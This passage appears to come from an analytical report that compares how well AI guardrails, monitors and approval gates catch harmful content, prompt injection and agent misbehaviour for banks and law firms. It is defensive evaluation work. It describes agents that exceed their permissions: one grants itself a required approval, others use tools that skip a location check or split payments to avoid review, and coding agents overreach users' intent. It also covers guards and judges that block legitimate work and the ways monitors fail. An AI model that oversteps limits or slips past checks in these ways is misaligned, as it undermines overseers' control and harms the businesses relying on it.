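On content moderation, the best specialised guardrails and the best general models detect about equally well, but the specialised ones are about five times faster. A guardrail that is too slow may not work at all. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.12 seconds in this test, over Copilot Studio's one-second limit. Cost depends mostly on how the customer runs the model. Checking a thousand requests with Qwen3Guard costs 12.9 cents, or 0.4 cents if the customer's computer processes them in batches.

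The false positive rates of zero come from 300 harmless items that the researchers chose because they were unambiguous, so the rates are weak evidence of whether a guardrail would wrongly flag a compliance officer's question about how money laundering works.

General models do better than dedicated detectors at detecting jailbreaks. Every dedicated detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, and their median false positive rate was 50.4%, against 14.2% for general models. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 15.9%. Lakera Guard's false positive rate was very high, at 81.9%, but it depends on how the prompts were labelled. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless question inside a typical jailbreak as harmless, because they care about the intent. A bank that wants to know whenever anyone tries a jailbreak would count many of those flags as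 correct.

Buying a newer or larger general model mainly reduces false alarms. In the jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but it caught only about one percentage point more of the harmful prompts.

The study covers only text, with no tool calls, working agents or real customer traffic. A high rank therefore shows that a product detects bad text, but not whether it would detect a bad payment.

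### Accuracy and confidence

Other tests show why separate error rates matter. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B was right 54% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 68% of the time, but they erred in opposite directions. Llama missed 8% of harmful items and flagged 85% of harmless ones, so as a guardrail it would stop most of a company's work. OLMo flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones.

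Hu also recorded how confident each model was, which matters for approval gates that send only the doubtful cases to a person. All six general models in the main comparison were overconfident. A simple statistical correction reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any verdicts. Sending the least confident cases to a reviewer lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, but the size of the drop varied because some models are confident even when they are wrong.

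The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms and their confidence was better calibrated, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their documentation covers. A buyer should therefore compare a guard's documented categories with the harms the company worries about before looking at the guard's overall score.

### StepShield and the base rate

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on trajectories of coding agents. They collected 127 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as stealing data or destroying a database, from security records and their own experience. Language models then generated pairs of trajectories for the same task, one in which the agent does its job and one in which it goes wrong at a known step. Four reviewers with a security background checked the trajectories. The main results come from 108 harmful and 108 clean trajectories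 from patterns that nobody had used to develop the monitors.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Share of detections within three steps of the first harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| Model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

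The last column is the study's main contribution. Picking a step at random would have given 24%, so the text patterns did no better than chance on timing. More than three-quarters of their alarms in harmful trajectories came before the agent had done anything wrong, yet recall as usually calculated includes them as successes.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to live supervision. That goes too far if it includes policy engines, because a rule that caps payments at $50,000 only compares two numbers and doesn't have to infer intent from suspicious words in code. The combined monitor, in which patterns could decide a case either way without running the judge, did much worse than the judge alone. This result is more worrying for vendors, because many products first run checks that need little compute.

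The judge's figures look good, but how useful its alarms are depends on the base rate, *b*. With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the researchers' larger collection, 8.1% of trajectories are harmful. Putting in the judge's figures gives:

0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60

So about 60% of its alarms would be correct. The picture changes quickly as harm gets rarer. For 100,000 tasks:

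| Base rate | Harmful tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% |
| 1% | 954 | 5,544 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% |

If one task in a thousand is harmful, reviewers would have to go through almost 5,700 alarms per 100,000 tasks to find 95 real problems. At three minutes per alarm, that would take about 284 hours. If the guardrail blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 5,594 legitimate tasks. For half of the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 0.1%.

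Felicia and colleagues call a base rate of 8.1% realistic and even conservative, partly because other studies report higher failure rates, but the studies they cite include benchmarks that put agents in situations designed to go wrong. The rate for a bank's payment agent in routine use should be far below 8.1%, and the bank would have to estimate its own rate before it could use a vendor's figures. The 5.6% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs. A 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so even at a base rate of 8.1% the precision could be from about 42% to 76%.

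### Financial services

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the financial data company Bloomberg examined whether general-purpose guard models recognise the industry's risks. They defined categories such as disclosing confidential information, recommending a trade and suggesting a strategy that could manipulate a market. Many of these are harmless in ordinary conversation, but a firm may break the rules if its chatbot answers a question such as "Should I sell my shares?"

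Staff with backgrounds in finance, engineering and security then tried to make Bloomberg's question-answering systems misbehave. Their attempts produced 10,400 user inputs and 7,340 system outputs. At least three trained people labelled most of these by majority vote. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions, which a guardrail should let through.

With their standard settings, four guard models caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and an even smaller share of the unsafe outputs. They almost never flagged ordinary questions. Adding Bloomberg's categories to their instructions hardly helped. ShieldGemma's detection rate rose the most, from 10% to 35%, but it then also flagged 32.8% of the ordinary questions.

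All four models are now old, and the study is best read as history. Poly-Guard, a larger test that also dates from 2025, covers finance as one of eight fields. To build it, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including a FINRA report for the finance part. They had loosely restricted language models write texts that break each rule, along with similar texts that comply with it. They then ran 19 guard models and moderation services. The four models from Bloomberg's study were among them, so their results can be set side by side:

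| Guard model | Recall on Bloomberg's inputs | Recall on Poly-Guard's finance cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 49.0% (8B version) |
| AEGIS Permissive | 17% | 32.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 1.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | – | 86.0% |

IBM's Granite Guardian had the best finance score, with an F1 of 90.4%. Among commercial services, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 53.0% of the finance violations and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. Llama Guard 2 caught 82.8%, but its F1 was only 64.6%, which implies a precision of about 53%. Since the test has roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the model must also have flagged most of the safe ones.

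Granite Guardian may not close the gap Bloomberg found. Poly-Guard's finance cases concern fraud, insider trading, money laundering and disinformation, which look suspicious to anyone. Bloomberg's categories include content that is improper only because a regulated firm says it, and a guard model that detects the obvious cases very well could still fail to detect this kind. Two Poly-Guard authors also list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

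Scores also fall when testers adapt their attacks to the guardrail, and Kang and colleagues found that all 19 models were vulnerable to this.

### Legal contracts

Software that reviews contracts must read documents written by the other party, which may plant instructions for the software. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested whether eleven openly available prompt-injection guards could find such instructions without flagging ordinary legal language. They divided 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones into chunks, and counted a contract as flagged if any chunk scored above the guard's default threshold.

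With no instructions planted in the private contracts, the share flagged ranged from zero to 92.39% across the eleven guards. The guard that flagged none also barely reacted to planted instructions. As a baseline, the researchers wrote five simple text patterns, which recognised two of the nine kinds of planted instruction and flagged 0.29% of clean contracts. None of the guards did better than these patterns at both detecting planted instructions and leaving clean contracts unflagged.

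PIGuard is the most useful case because it also appears in the earlier comparison by Waibl and colleagues, where it wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. Here it wrongly flagged 8.64% of the clean private contracts and 11.96% of the clean public ones. Part of the difference comes from length. A typical contract has 13 chunks, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If each chunk had a 0.3% chance and the chances were independent, about 4% of such contracts would be flagged. The rest of the difference is presumably due to the language of contracts, which are full of commands. A law firm that bought PIGuard because of the 0.3% figure could therefore get about 30 times as many false alarms as it expected.

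The study includes a control worth copying in other tests. The researchers added harmless text to the same contracts to see whether a guard reacts to the attack or to any insertion. One guard from Horizon Labs, trained on attacks in documents, scored the attacked version of a private contract higher than the original about 90% of the time. It also scored the version with harmless text higher about 83% of the time, so most of its apparent ability to detect attacks was a reaction to added text of any kind.

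General models did far better. Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions written for this task, always scored the attacked contract higher and flagged no clean ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, flagged 1.67% of the clean private contracts. The researchers also had Haiku read everything and Opus check only what Haiku flagged. This caught 90% of the attacks on private contracts, with no false alarms, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout. StepShield's combined monitor failed, but this one worked because Haiku missed little and its flags counted only if Opus confirmed them.

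By contrast, Waibl and colleagues found that no general model caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections. But they had told the general models to look for harmful content, and warned that instructions about injection might narrow the gap. The contract study suggests that they were right, and that the wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Its perfect score is probably too high, because the researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, and the same team wrote both the main set of attacks and the instructions for detecting them.

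### Industrial plants and hospitals

All of these tests count errors as if they were equal. A guardrail that misses a $20 refund and one that misses a $48,000 payment have the same recall. ADMITBench, the framework for AI advice in industrial plants, takes a different approach. It checks each piece of advice against five conditions: the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the advice addresses the hazard, the action is permitted, and its physical consequences are acceptable. Only advice that passes all five gets a score:

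A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

The five terms rate evidence, understanding of the hazard, permissibility, consequences and usefulness, each from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a cooling failure in a reactor, cites the right sensors and proposes a permitted action, but the action would overheat the vessel. With full marks for everything except consequences, the advice would get 0.70 from the formula alone, but the framework's rule gives it no score at all. Misra and colleagues chose this over a score of zero because advice with a zero would still be included in the rankings. If nine pieces of advice scored 0.9 and one dangerous one scored zero, the average would still look acceptable at 0.81.

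A bank could use the same rule to compare guardrails, for example by rejecting any product that lets through a payment to an account changed the day before, regardless of its overall recall. ADMITBench is only a framework so far. Its first release covers a reactor and a distillation column, has no secret test cases and reports no results for any model. Its authors chose the weights, and somebody at each plant would have to write and review the conditions.

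There is much less evidence for hospitals. None of Poly-Guard's eight fields is medical. Felicia and colleagues mention that GuardAgent, one of the research designs that turn requests into executable checks, reached 98% accuracy on a healthcare benchmark. As with Llama and OLMo, the accuracy figure does not show whether the remaining 2% were harmless actions that the guardrail stopped or dangerous ones that it allowed. A hospital would need to know that, and how accurate the guardrail is on the hospital's own records.

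### Test items that leak into training

A guard model may do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same items. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by 6.5 points. Young suggests that public prompts had leaked into the training data.

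Leaks may well explain some of this, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The new prompts often present harmful requests as research or business. Only 10 of them are harmless, while the public set appears to include at least 500 harmless prompts. Even without a leak, a guard that never flagged anything would score roughly 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since the sources it lists add up to 1,545 prompts but it gives the total as 1,445.

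The results of Waibl and colleagues also suggest that leaks are not the whole explanation. Only about 40% of their harmful requests came from earlier collections, yet Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% overall. Even if it caught every reused request, it must have caught about 91% of the rest. Qwen3Guard probably recognises plain harmful requests whether or not it has seen them, but struggles with those in professional language. That would be a problem for banks and law firms, where nearly every request is in professional language.

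Generated test items can also favour models related to the one that wrote them. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems, on a test that included items written by another Mistral model. After a different model paraphrased those items, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The researchers think the small model had picked up on traces of the other Mistral model's style. StepShield may have a similar problem, because OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write its trajectories and its best monitor also runs on an OpenAI model.

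### Disagreement about labels

Errors in the labels limit how high a guardrail can score. Hu had two other language models relabel 150 items under the original benchmarks' policies. Their agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, 0.89 means that the model disagreed with the existing labels on about 8 of the 150.

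That is good agreement, but the disagreement is still more than 5%, which is larger than the gap between the leaders in many comparisons. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the five systems best at recognising harmful answers are within 1.8 points of each other. Their order could easily change if somebody else labelled the items, so a buyer should treat them as tied and choose by delay, cost or false alarms.

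The labels are also least reliable for the hardest cases. In StepShield, reviewers had to agree on the exact step where a trajectory goes wrong, and their agreement was 0.82. The Bloomberg researchers kept refining the labelling instructions during the study, and two experts labelled 2,337 of the examples using only the list of categories.

### Thresholds chosen after the fact

If testers try many thresholds on the test cases and report only the best result, part of that result is luck, because the threshold fits chance features of those cases. Testers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on separate cases and keeping it fixed during the test.

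The choice of which labels count as harmful can also act as a threshold. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, which raises recall at the risk of more false alarms. Their 94.9% score for Qwen3Guard therefore doesn't apply to a customer who blocks only text labelled unsafe.

### Vendors that test themselves

Vendors publish many of the available figures, and they choose the test, the competitors and the threshold. Waibl and colleagues point out that the vendor behind the AI Guardrails Index, a public ranking of 24 systems, put its own products at the top of most categories.

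Gate AI, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, has an unusually detailed self-evaluation. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) divided 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks into five parts. They trained the detector on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. The average F1 was about 98.6%.

That number is less impressive than it looks. By the paper's calculation, a detector that flags every sample would score 84.4%, because about 73% of the samples are attacks. The method also favours Gate AI, which had trained on other samples from each benchmark.

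Goehausen and Sousa took the competing products' scores from publications, some of which are self-evaluations, rather than running the products themselves. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted Gate AI's threshold on each benchmark until its false positive rate matched the competitor's published rate. They made this adjustment on the same samples they used for the score, which they admit is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates Gate AI's result. Lakera had published no false positive rate for three of the data sets, so they assumed 1%, and nobody can tell whether the two products were operating at comparable settings there.

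The paper is also unclear about how the researchers chose the threshold for its headline result. According to one passage, they chose it from the predictions on the test parts. According to another, they chose it without seeing the samples it was scored on. The thresholds from the five rounds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which the researchers describe as tight clustering.

They deserve credit for disclosing most of this and for running a harder test, in which they removed one benchmark from training and tested Gate AI only on that benchmark. This is much closer to how the product would be used, because a customer's data was not in the training set either. On one benchmark of role-play prompts, the detector scored well below its average.

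## What experiments with working agents show

A test on recorded cases ends with the guardrail's decision, but a working agent keeps acting afterward. If a guardrail blocks the $48,000 supplier payment, the agent might ask an employee to confirm the account, resubmit the payment, split it into smaller payments that need no approval, or give up and leave the supplier unpaid. A closed-loop test runs the agent with the guardrail switched on to find out which of these happens.

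Small error rates also add up over a task. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of harmless calls and a task takes four calls, about 19% of harmless tasks will have at least one call wrongly blocked. How many of those tasks fail depends on how the agent reacts to the block.

Researchers usually run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a guardrail. They compare how often harm occurs, how many harmless tasks the agent completes, how many extra steps it takes and how long it waits. The run without a guardrail is essential because agents resist many attacks and fail some harmless tasks on their own.

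### Two guard models at work

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested *StepGuard*, a small guard model that checks each tool call before it runs. When StepGuard flags a call, the agent receives a prompt to reconsider, without the guard's reasons. The researchers ran one agent, based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in three environments and changed only the guard. Like AgentDojo, AgentDyn plants hostile instructions in data, but its tasks are longer and less predictable. In AgentHarm, users ask for harmful things such as fraud, and a separate set of harmless tasks shows how much the guard hinders legitimate work.

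| Guard | Attacks succeeding, AgentDojo | Attacks succeeding, AgentDyn | Harm score, AgentHarm | Harmless tasks done, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks done, AgentDyn | Harmless tasks done, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 21.2% | 22.8 | 89.7% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 9.3% | 3.4 | 90.7% | 66.7% | 52.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 20.0% | 1.3 | 85.3% | 70.0% | 18.7% |
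| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 13.8% | 5.4 | 92.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline result is that StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 points. Both figures are averages over AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They exclude AgentHarm, where the completion rate fell by 18.1 points, so the guarded agent finished about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. Averaged over all three environments, the completion rate fell by 7.9 points.

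The AgentHarm result matters to banks. Zheng and colleagues found that 43.6% of StepGuard's false alarms on labelled cases were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and an agent that pays suppliers uses a sensitive tool in nearly every task.

ShieldAgent-THU's results show that a guardrail's scores on recorded cases can be a poor guide to its performance in a working system. On labelled examples, it caught 96.4% of unsafe actions but cleared only 42.3% of safe ones. Its performance on AgentHarm was roughly what those scores would suggest, with nearly every attack stopped and most harmless work disrupted. On AgentDojo, however, most of the attacks that had worked without a guardrail still worked, and the agent completed almost as many harmless tasks as before.

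Reducing false alarms can help a working agent more than results on labelled examples suggest. StepGuard cleared 75.3% of safe examples when trained one way and 78.4% when trained another, a gain of about three points. With the second version, the share of harmless tasks completed rose by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while the share of successful attacks rose by only 0.3 points on each. The gain in completed tasks was probably larger because every call in a task is another chance for a wrong block.

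*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built to stop harm that develops over several steps. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link. The guard keeps a compact numerical summary of the trajectory, predicts how the next action would change it, and holds the action if the risk has built up too far. It can also block an action that looks dangerous on its own.

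For the live test, Lin and colleagues took 100 cases from a security benchmark and gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 imitation tools. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Guard | Unsafe cases that ended safely (of 48) | Harmless cases completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |

The agent caused far fewer harmful outcomes with DreamGuard than without a guardrail, but it completed two fewer harmless tasks, and 13 unsafe cases still ended in harm. DreamGuard prevented harm in only three more cases than TS-Guard did.

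The ranking also changed between recorded and live tests. On recorded trajectories from the same benchmark, PolicyGuard intervened in 85.1% of unsafe cases and DreamGuard in 77.2%. A buyer choosing by recall on the recorded cases would have picked PolicyGuard, but it protected only half of the unsafe cases in the live test.

As the paper defines it, DreamGuard's live threshold allowed false alarms on up to 60% of the safe trajectories used for calibration. Either the agent recovered from most false alarms, or they were much rarer than the threshold allowed.

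The guards differ more in delay than in accuracy. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call because it doesn't need a language model to write an answer. StepGuard takes about 600 milliseconds per call, which adds up to 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, or 7% of the total time. Both averages are within Copilot Studio's one-second limit. The choice of guard may also affect how many calls the agent makes. StepGuard checked an average of 4.22 calls per task and ShieldAgent-THU checked 5.86, perhaps because the agent kept trying again after being wrongly blocked.

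### What refusals cost ordinary work

Kekatos and colleagues, whose paper gave the evacuation-flight example, tested a shield based on run-time verification. The shield tries each proposed call on a copy of the records and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, planned medical evacuations with and without the shield, and with and without a planted instruction. Each of the four conditions had 12 runs.

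| Runs | Reached the forbidden state without the shield | Reached it with the shield | Refusals per run with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| Harmless | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

The shield refused nearly twice as many calls in harmless runs as in attacked ones. It refused about 55 calls over the 12 harmless runs, a setting where the unshielded agent went wrong once. At that rate, if a bank's agents handled 1,000 harmless tasks a day, there would be about 4,600 refusals. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take 230 hours of staff time a day, so nearly all the refusals would have to go back to the agent rather than to a reviewer.

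The agent can propose something else after a refusal, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the task failed. The researchers don't report how many of these runs finished their work, so the 4.6 refusals show how often the agent was interrupted, not how much work was lost. A larger model might also need fewer attempts.

Their second experiment does measure lost output. It replaced the language model with a scripted planner that sends a casualty's record to the fastest hospital and was not given the rules on releasing records. Across 400 runs, the planner broke a rule in 77% without the shield and in none with it. The shield reduced the share of runs that ended in a delivery from 100% to 85%. It blocked at least one call in 308 runs, and the planner still made a compliant delivery in 248 of them. The planner correctly abandoned the other 60 because no permitted hospital was within reach. The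 median overhead was two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning.

This recovery rate depends on how the planner uses the reason for a refusal. The planner is a script that tries the next hospital if the destination is wrong and requests an approval if one is missing. A language model may not respond as well, and an agent guarded by StepGuard never receives the reason. Explaining refusals could also help an attacker, although the researchers found no such effect in a small test.

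Giving the agent the rules in advance should also reduce refusals, since it would be less likely to try sending a record to a hospital that isn't allowed to receive it. The shield would still be necessary because an agent can misinterpret the rules or fail to follow them.

Attempts to get past the shield exposed faults that were not apparent from its rules. Three tools could place a record somewhere without triggering the location check, and a live agent stumbled on one of these routes by itself. The agent could also grant itself a required approval and then release the record. The researchers fixed this by counting only approvals from someone other than the agent. A bank has the same problem if its payment agent can write to the approvals table.

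### Four ways to score the same work

Closed-loop results also depend on who or what decides whether a run went well. DreamGuard's live test, for example, used a model judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, examined this choice on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The study covered 90 airline and retail tasks, with two agent models, four guardrail settings and three repetitions, which makes 2,160 conversations. Four methods scored each one:

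- Native scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and passes or fails it.
- A second version of the judge also reads the company's policy.
- A commit-boundary check asks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

In one conversation, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the airline's policy does not allow it. Native scoring fails the conversation because the database is wrong. The judge passes it because the exchange is polite and the customer gets what he asked for. The commit-boundary check reports a change that should not have been made.

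Such disagreements were common. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, the judge passed 929. A judge that a vendor advertises as consistent could therefore be making the same mistake every time.

To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of the scores. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes and judged 55 conversations correct in every respect. Im then gave the judges the full transcripts and added stronger models:

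| Method | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Commit-boundary check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

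The policy made no useful difference to the small judge. With the policy, the strongest judge caught every forbidden change, but it also rejected almost three-quarters of the correct conversations. A bank that used this judge as a gate would prevent forbidden changes mostly by blocking work in general, including most work done correctly.

The commit-boundary check could not have missed any of the 11 forbidden changes, because the study counts a change as forbidden only if the answer key expected none, which is exactly what the check tests for. Its overall agreement with people is therefore a fairer measure than its perfect score, and by that measure it did not differ significantly from GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy.

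The check also doesn't examine what the change contains. In 53 conversations, people judged that the agent's decision to change the database was wrong, and the check caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The $48,000 supplier payment would also pass, because the task called for a payment and the agent made one. Native scoring caught 40 of the 53, but it needs a complete answer key, which a bank doesn't have for live work. The commit-boundary check needs only one fact per type of request.

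None of the methods judged policy compliance well. Labeling every conversation compliant would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four original methods did better.

### Why the gates made no clear difference

The same study tested three gates, which it added one at a time. With the first, a model checks each database change against the policy but only records its objections. The second also returns the objection to the agent, which gets up to two more attempts. If the model still objects after those, the change goes through anyway. Only the third gate can block a change and end the conversation.

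Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations, or 11.1%. Almost all were in the airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% in retail. Turning on all three gates produced no statistically significant improvement. The best sign of a benefit came from airline tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. Im paired runs of the same task with and without gates, and found 11 pairs with a forbidden change only without gates and 4 with one only with them. In retail tasks with GPT-4.1, the gates seemed to do harm, since 17 outcomes were right only without gates and 4 only with them, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

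The recorded trajectories suggest that truncated input was the cause. The checking model saw only the first 800 characters of each of the latest 20 messages. If this digest was still too long, the software cut it to eight messages. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the checker could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The gate then ended the conversation. In another, the digest left out the step where the customer proved her identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections. Tool results were longer in retail conversations, where 59.4% exceeded the 800-character limit, than in airline conversations, where 27.5% did.

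Im did not fix this fault and rerun the test, or measure how much of the overall result it explains. At least two other reasons are likely. The gates used GPT-4.1-mini with the policy document, a combination that approved all 11 forbidden changes when it served as a judge. The gates also rarely stopped anything. The third gate ended only 15 of the 540 conversations in which it was active. In retail there was almost nothing to prevent, so mistaken objections could easily outweigh any benefit.

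The result is therefore evidence against these particular gates, not approval gates in general. But a buyer could easily install a gate with the same fault, because any product that shortens a trajectory before checking it may remove the fact that makes an action legitimate.

### How far people agree about an agent's actions

An approval gate relies on a competent person being able to recognise a bad action, and the labelling for the tau2-bench study gives some evidence about whether people can. The two labellers independently answered three questions about each conversation. They had the policy, the full conversation and a list of the changes the agent had made.

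| Question | Agreement in the first round |
|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 84.2% |
| Was the decision to change the database, or not to, right? | 75.0% |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? | 65.0% |

After the two labellers met to align their criteria and judged compliance again, their agreement rose to 74.2%. But both had become more willing to answer "compliant", which makes agreement by chance more likely. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had to settle at least one disagreement in 62 of the 120 conversations.

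At 75% agreement, two reviewers would disagree on 25 of every 100 decisions to change the database, so whether a payment goes through could depend on who is on duty. Reviewers at a bank would probably have less time and less evidence than these labellers had. But judging one proposed payment may be easier than judging a whole conversation.

People also disagree about when an agent goes wrong. For three of the benchmarks in the DreamGuard study, two trained reviewers marked the first hazardous step in each trajectory. They chose exactly the same step between 79.6% and 88.1% of the time. A gate that requires approval only at the hazardous step therefore depends on a judgment that trained reviewers sometimes disagree on.

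Human reviewers are just as vulnerable to missing evidence. The software that prepared conversations for the tau2-bench labellers had the same kind of truncation fault as the gates, and Im fixed it before labelling began. Otherwise, even careful labellers would have judged incomplete records.

This evidence comes from only two labellers in the tau2-bench study, Im and a colleague at the same company. They reviewed finished conversations at their own pace, so their disagreement doesn't show the effects of fatigue or the temptation to approve whatever an agent recommends. Measuring those effects would require giving groups of reviewers different workloads in a realistic queue that includes some requests already known to be bad.

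### Simulated tasks, small samples and single agents

As in many labelled tests, the rates of harm in these experiments come from tasks that researchers designed to go wrong. The experiments can therefore measure how a guardrail changes the outcome of an attack, but not how many losses it would prevent in a year. They also use fixed attacks, which a real criminal would adapt.

Small samples limit the claims of perfect protection. The shield had no failures in 12 attacked runs, but its true failure rate could be as high as 24%, according to the researchers' 95% interval. The 400 scripted runs lower that limit to 1%, but only for situations like the ones the script generates. A shield that fails once in 1,000 runs would show no failures in 400 runs about two-thirds of the time. That rate may be far too high for a payment system that handles thousands of transactions a day.

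Each experiment also used only one agent or two closely related ones, so the results depend partly on how those agents react to a refusal. A more capable agent might find a permitted way to finish the task where Llama 3.2 3B keeps repeating itself. It might also be better at finding a tool the guardrail doesn't cover. None of the studies ran the same guardrail on both a weak agent and a leading one, so a bank that upgrades its agent's model can't assume the old results still apply.

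## What deployment records, incidents and surveys show

Deployment records could show how often agents overstep and how often guardrails interrupt legitimate work. But the most detailed published records cover coding agents and come from the companies that make those agents.

### Approvals and blocks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a model judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Low-risk operations such as reading a file go ahead unchecked, and the judge checks the rest. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is no, a second stage reasons about the action at more length and can still allow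 it.

Anthropic ran the judge on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

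Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could also be higher because the set includes only actions that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards, and omits overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the judge should see, so they are a lenient test.

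In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user's request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, did not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. A judge supervising a payment agent could similarly treat "Sort out the cash-machine firm's invoice" as approval of the $48,000 payment, even though the employee knew nothing about the new account.

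The post does not report how common overreach is, so readers cannot calculate the judge's precision. If one call in 1,000 was an overreach, then in 10,000 calls the judge would catch about eight of the ten overreaches and wrongly block about 40 harmless calls, so only one block in six would be correct. Anthropic limits the disruption by sending each refusal back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

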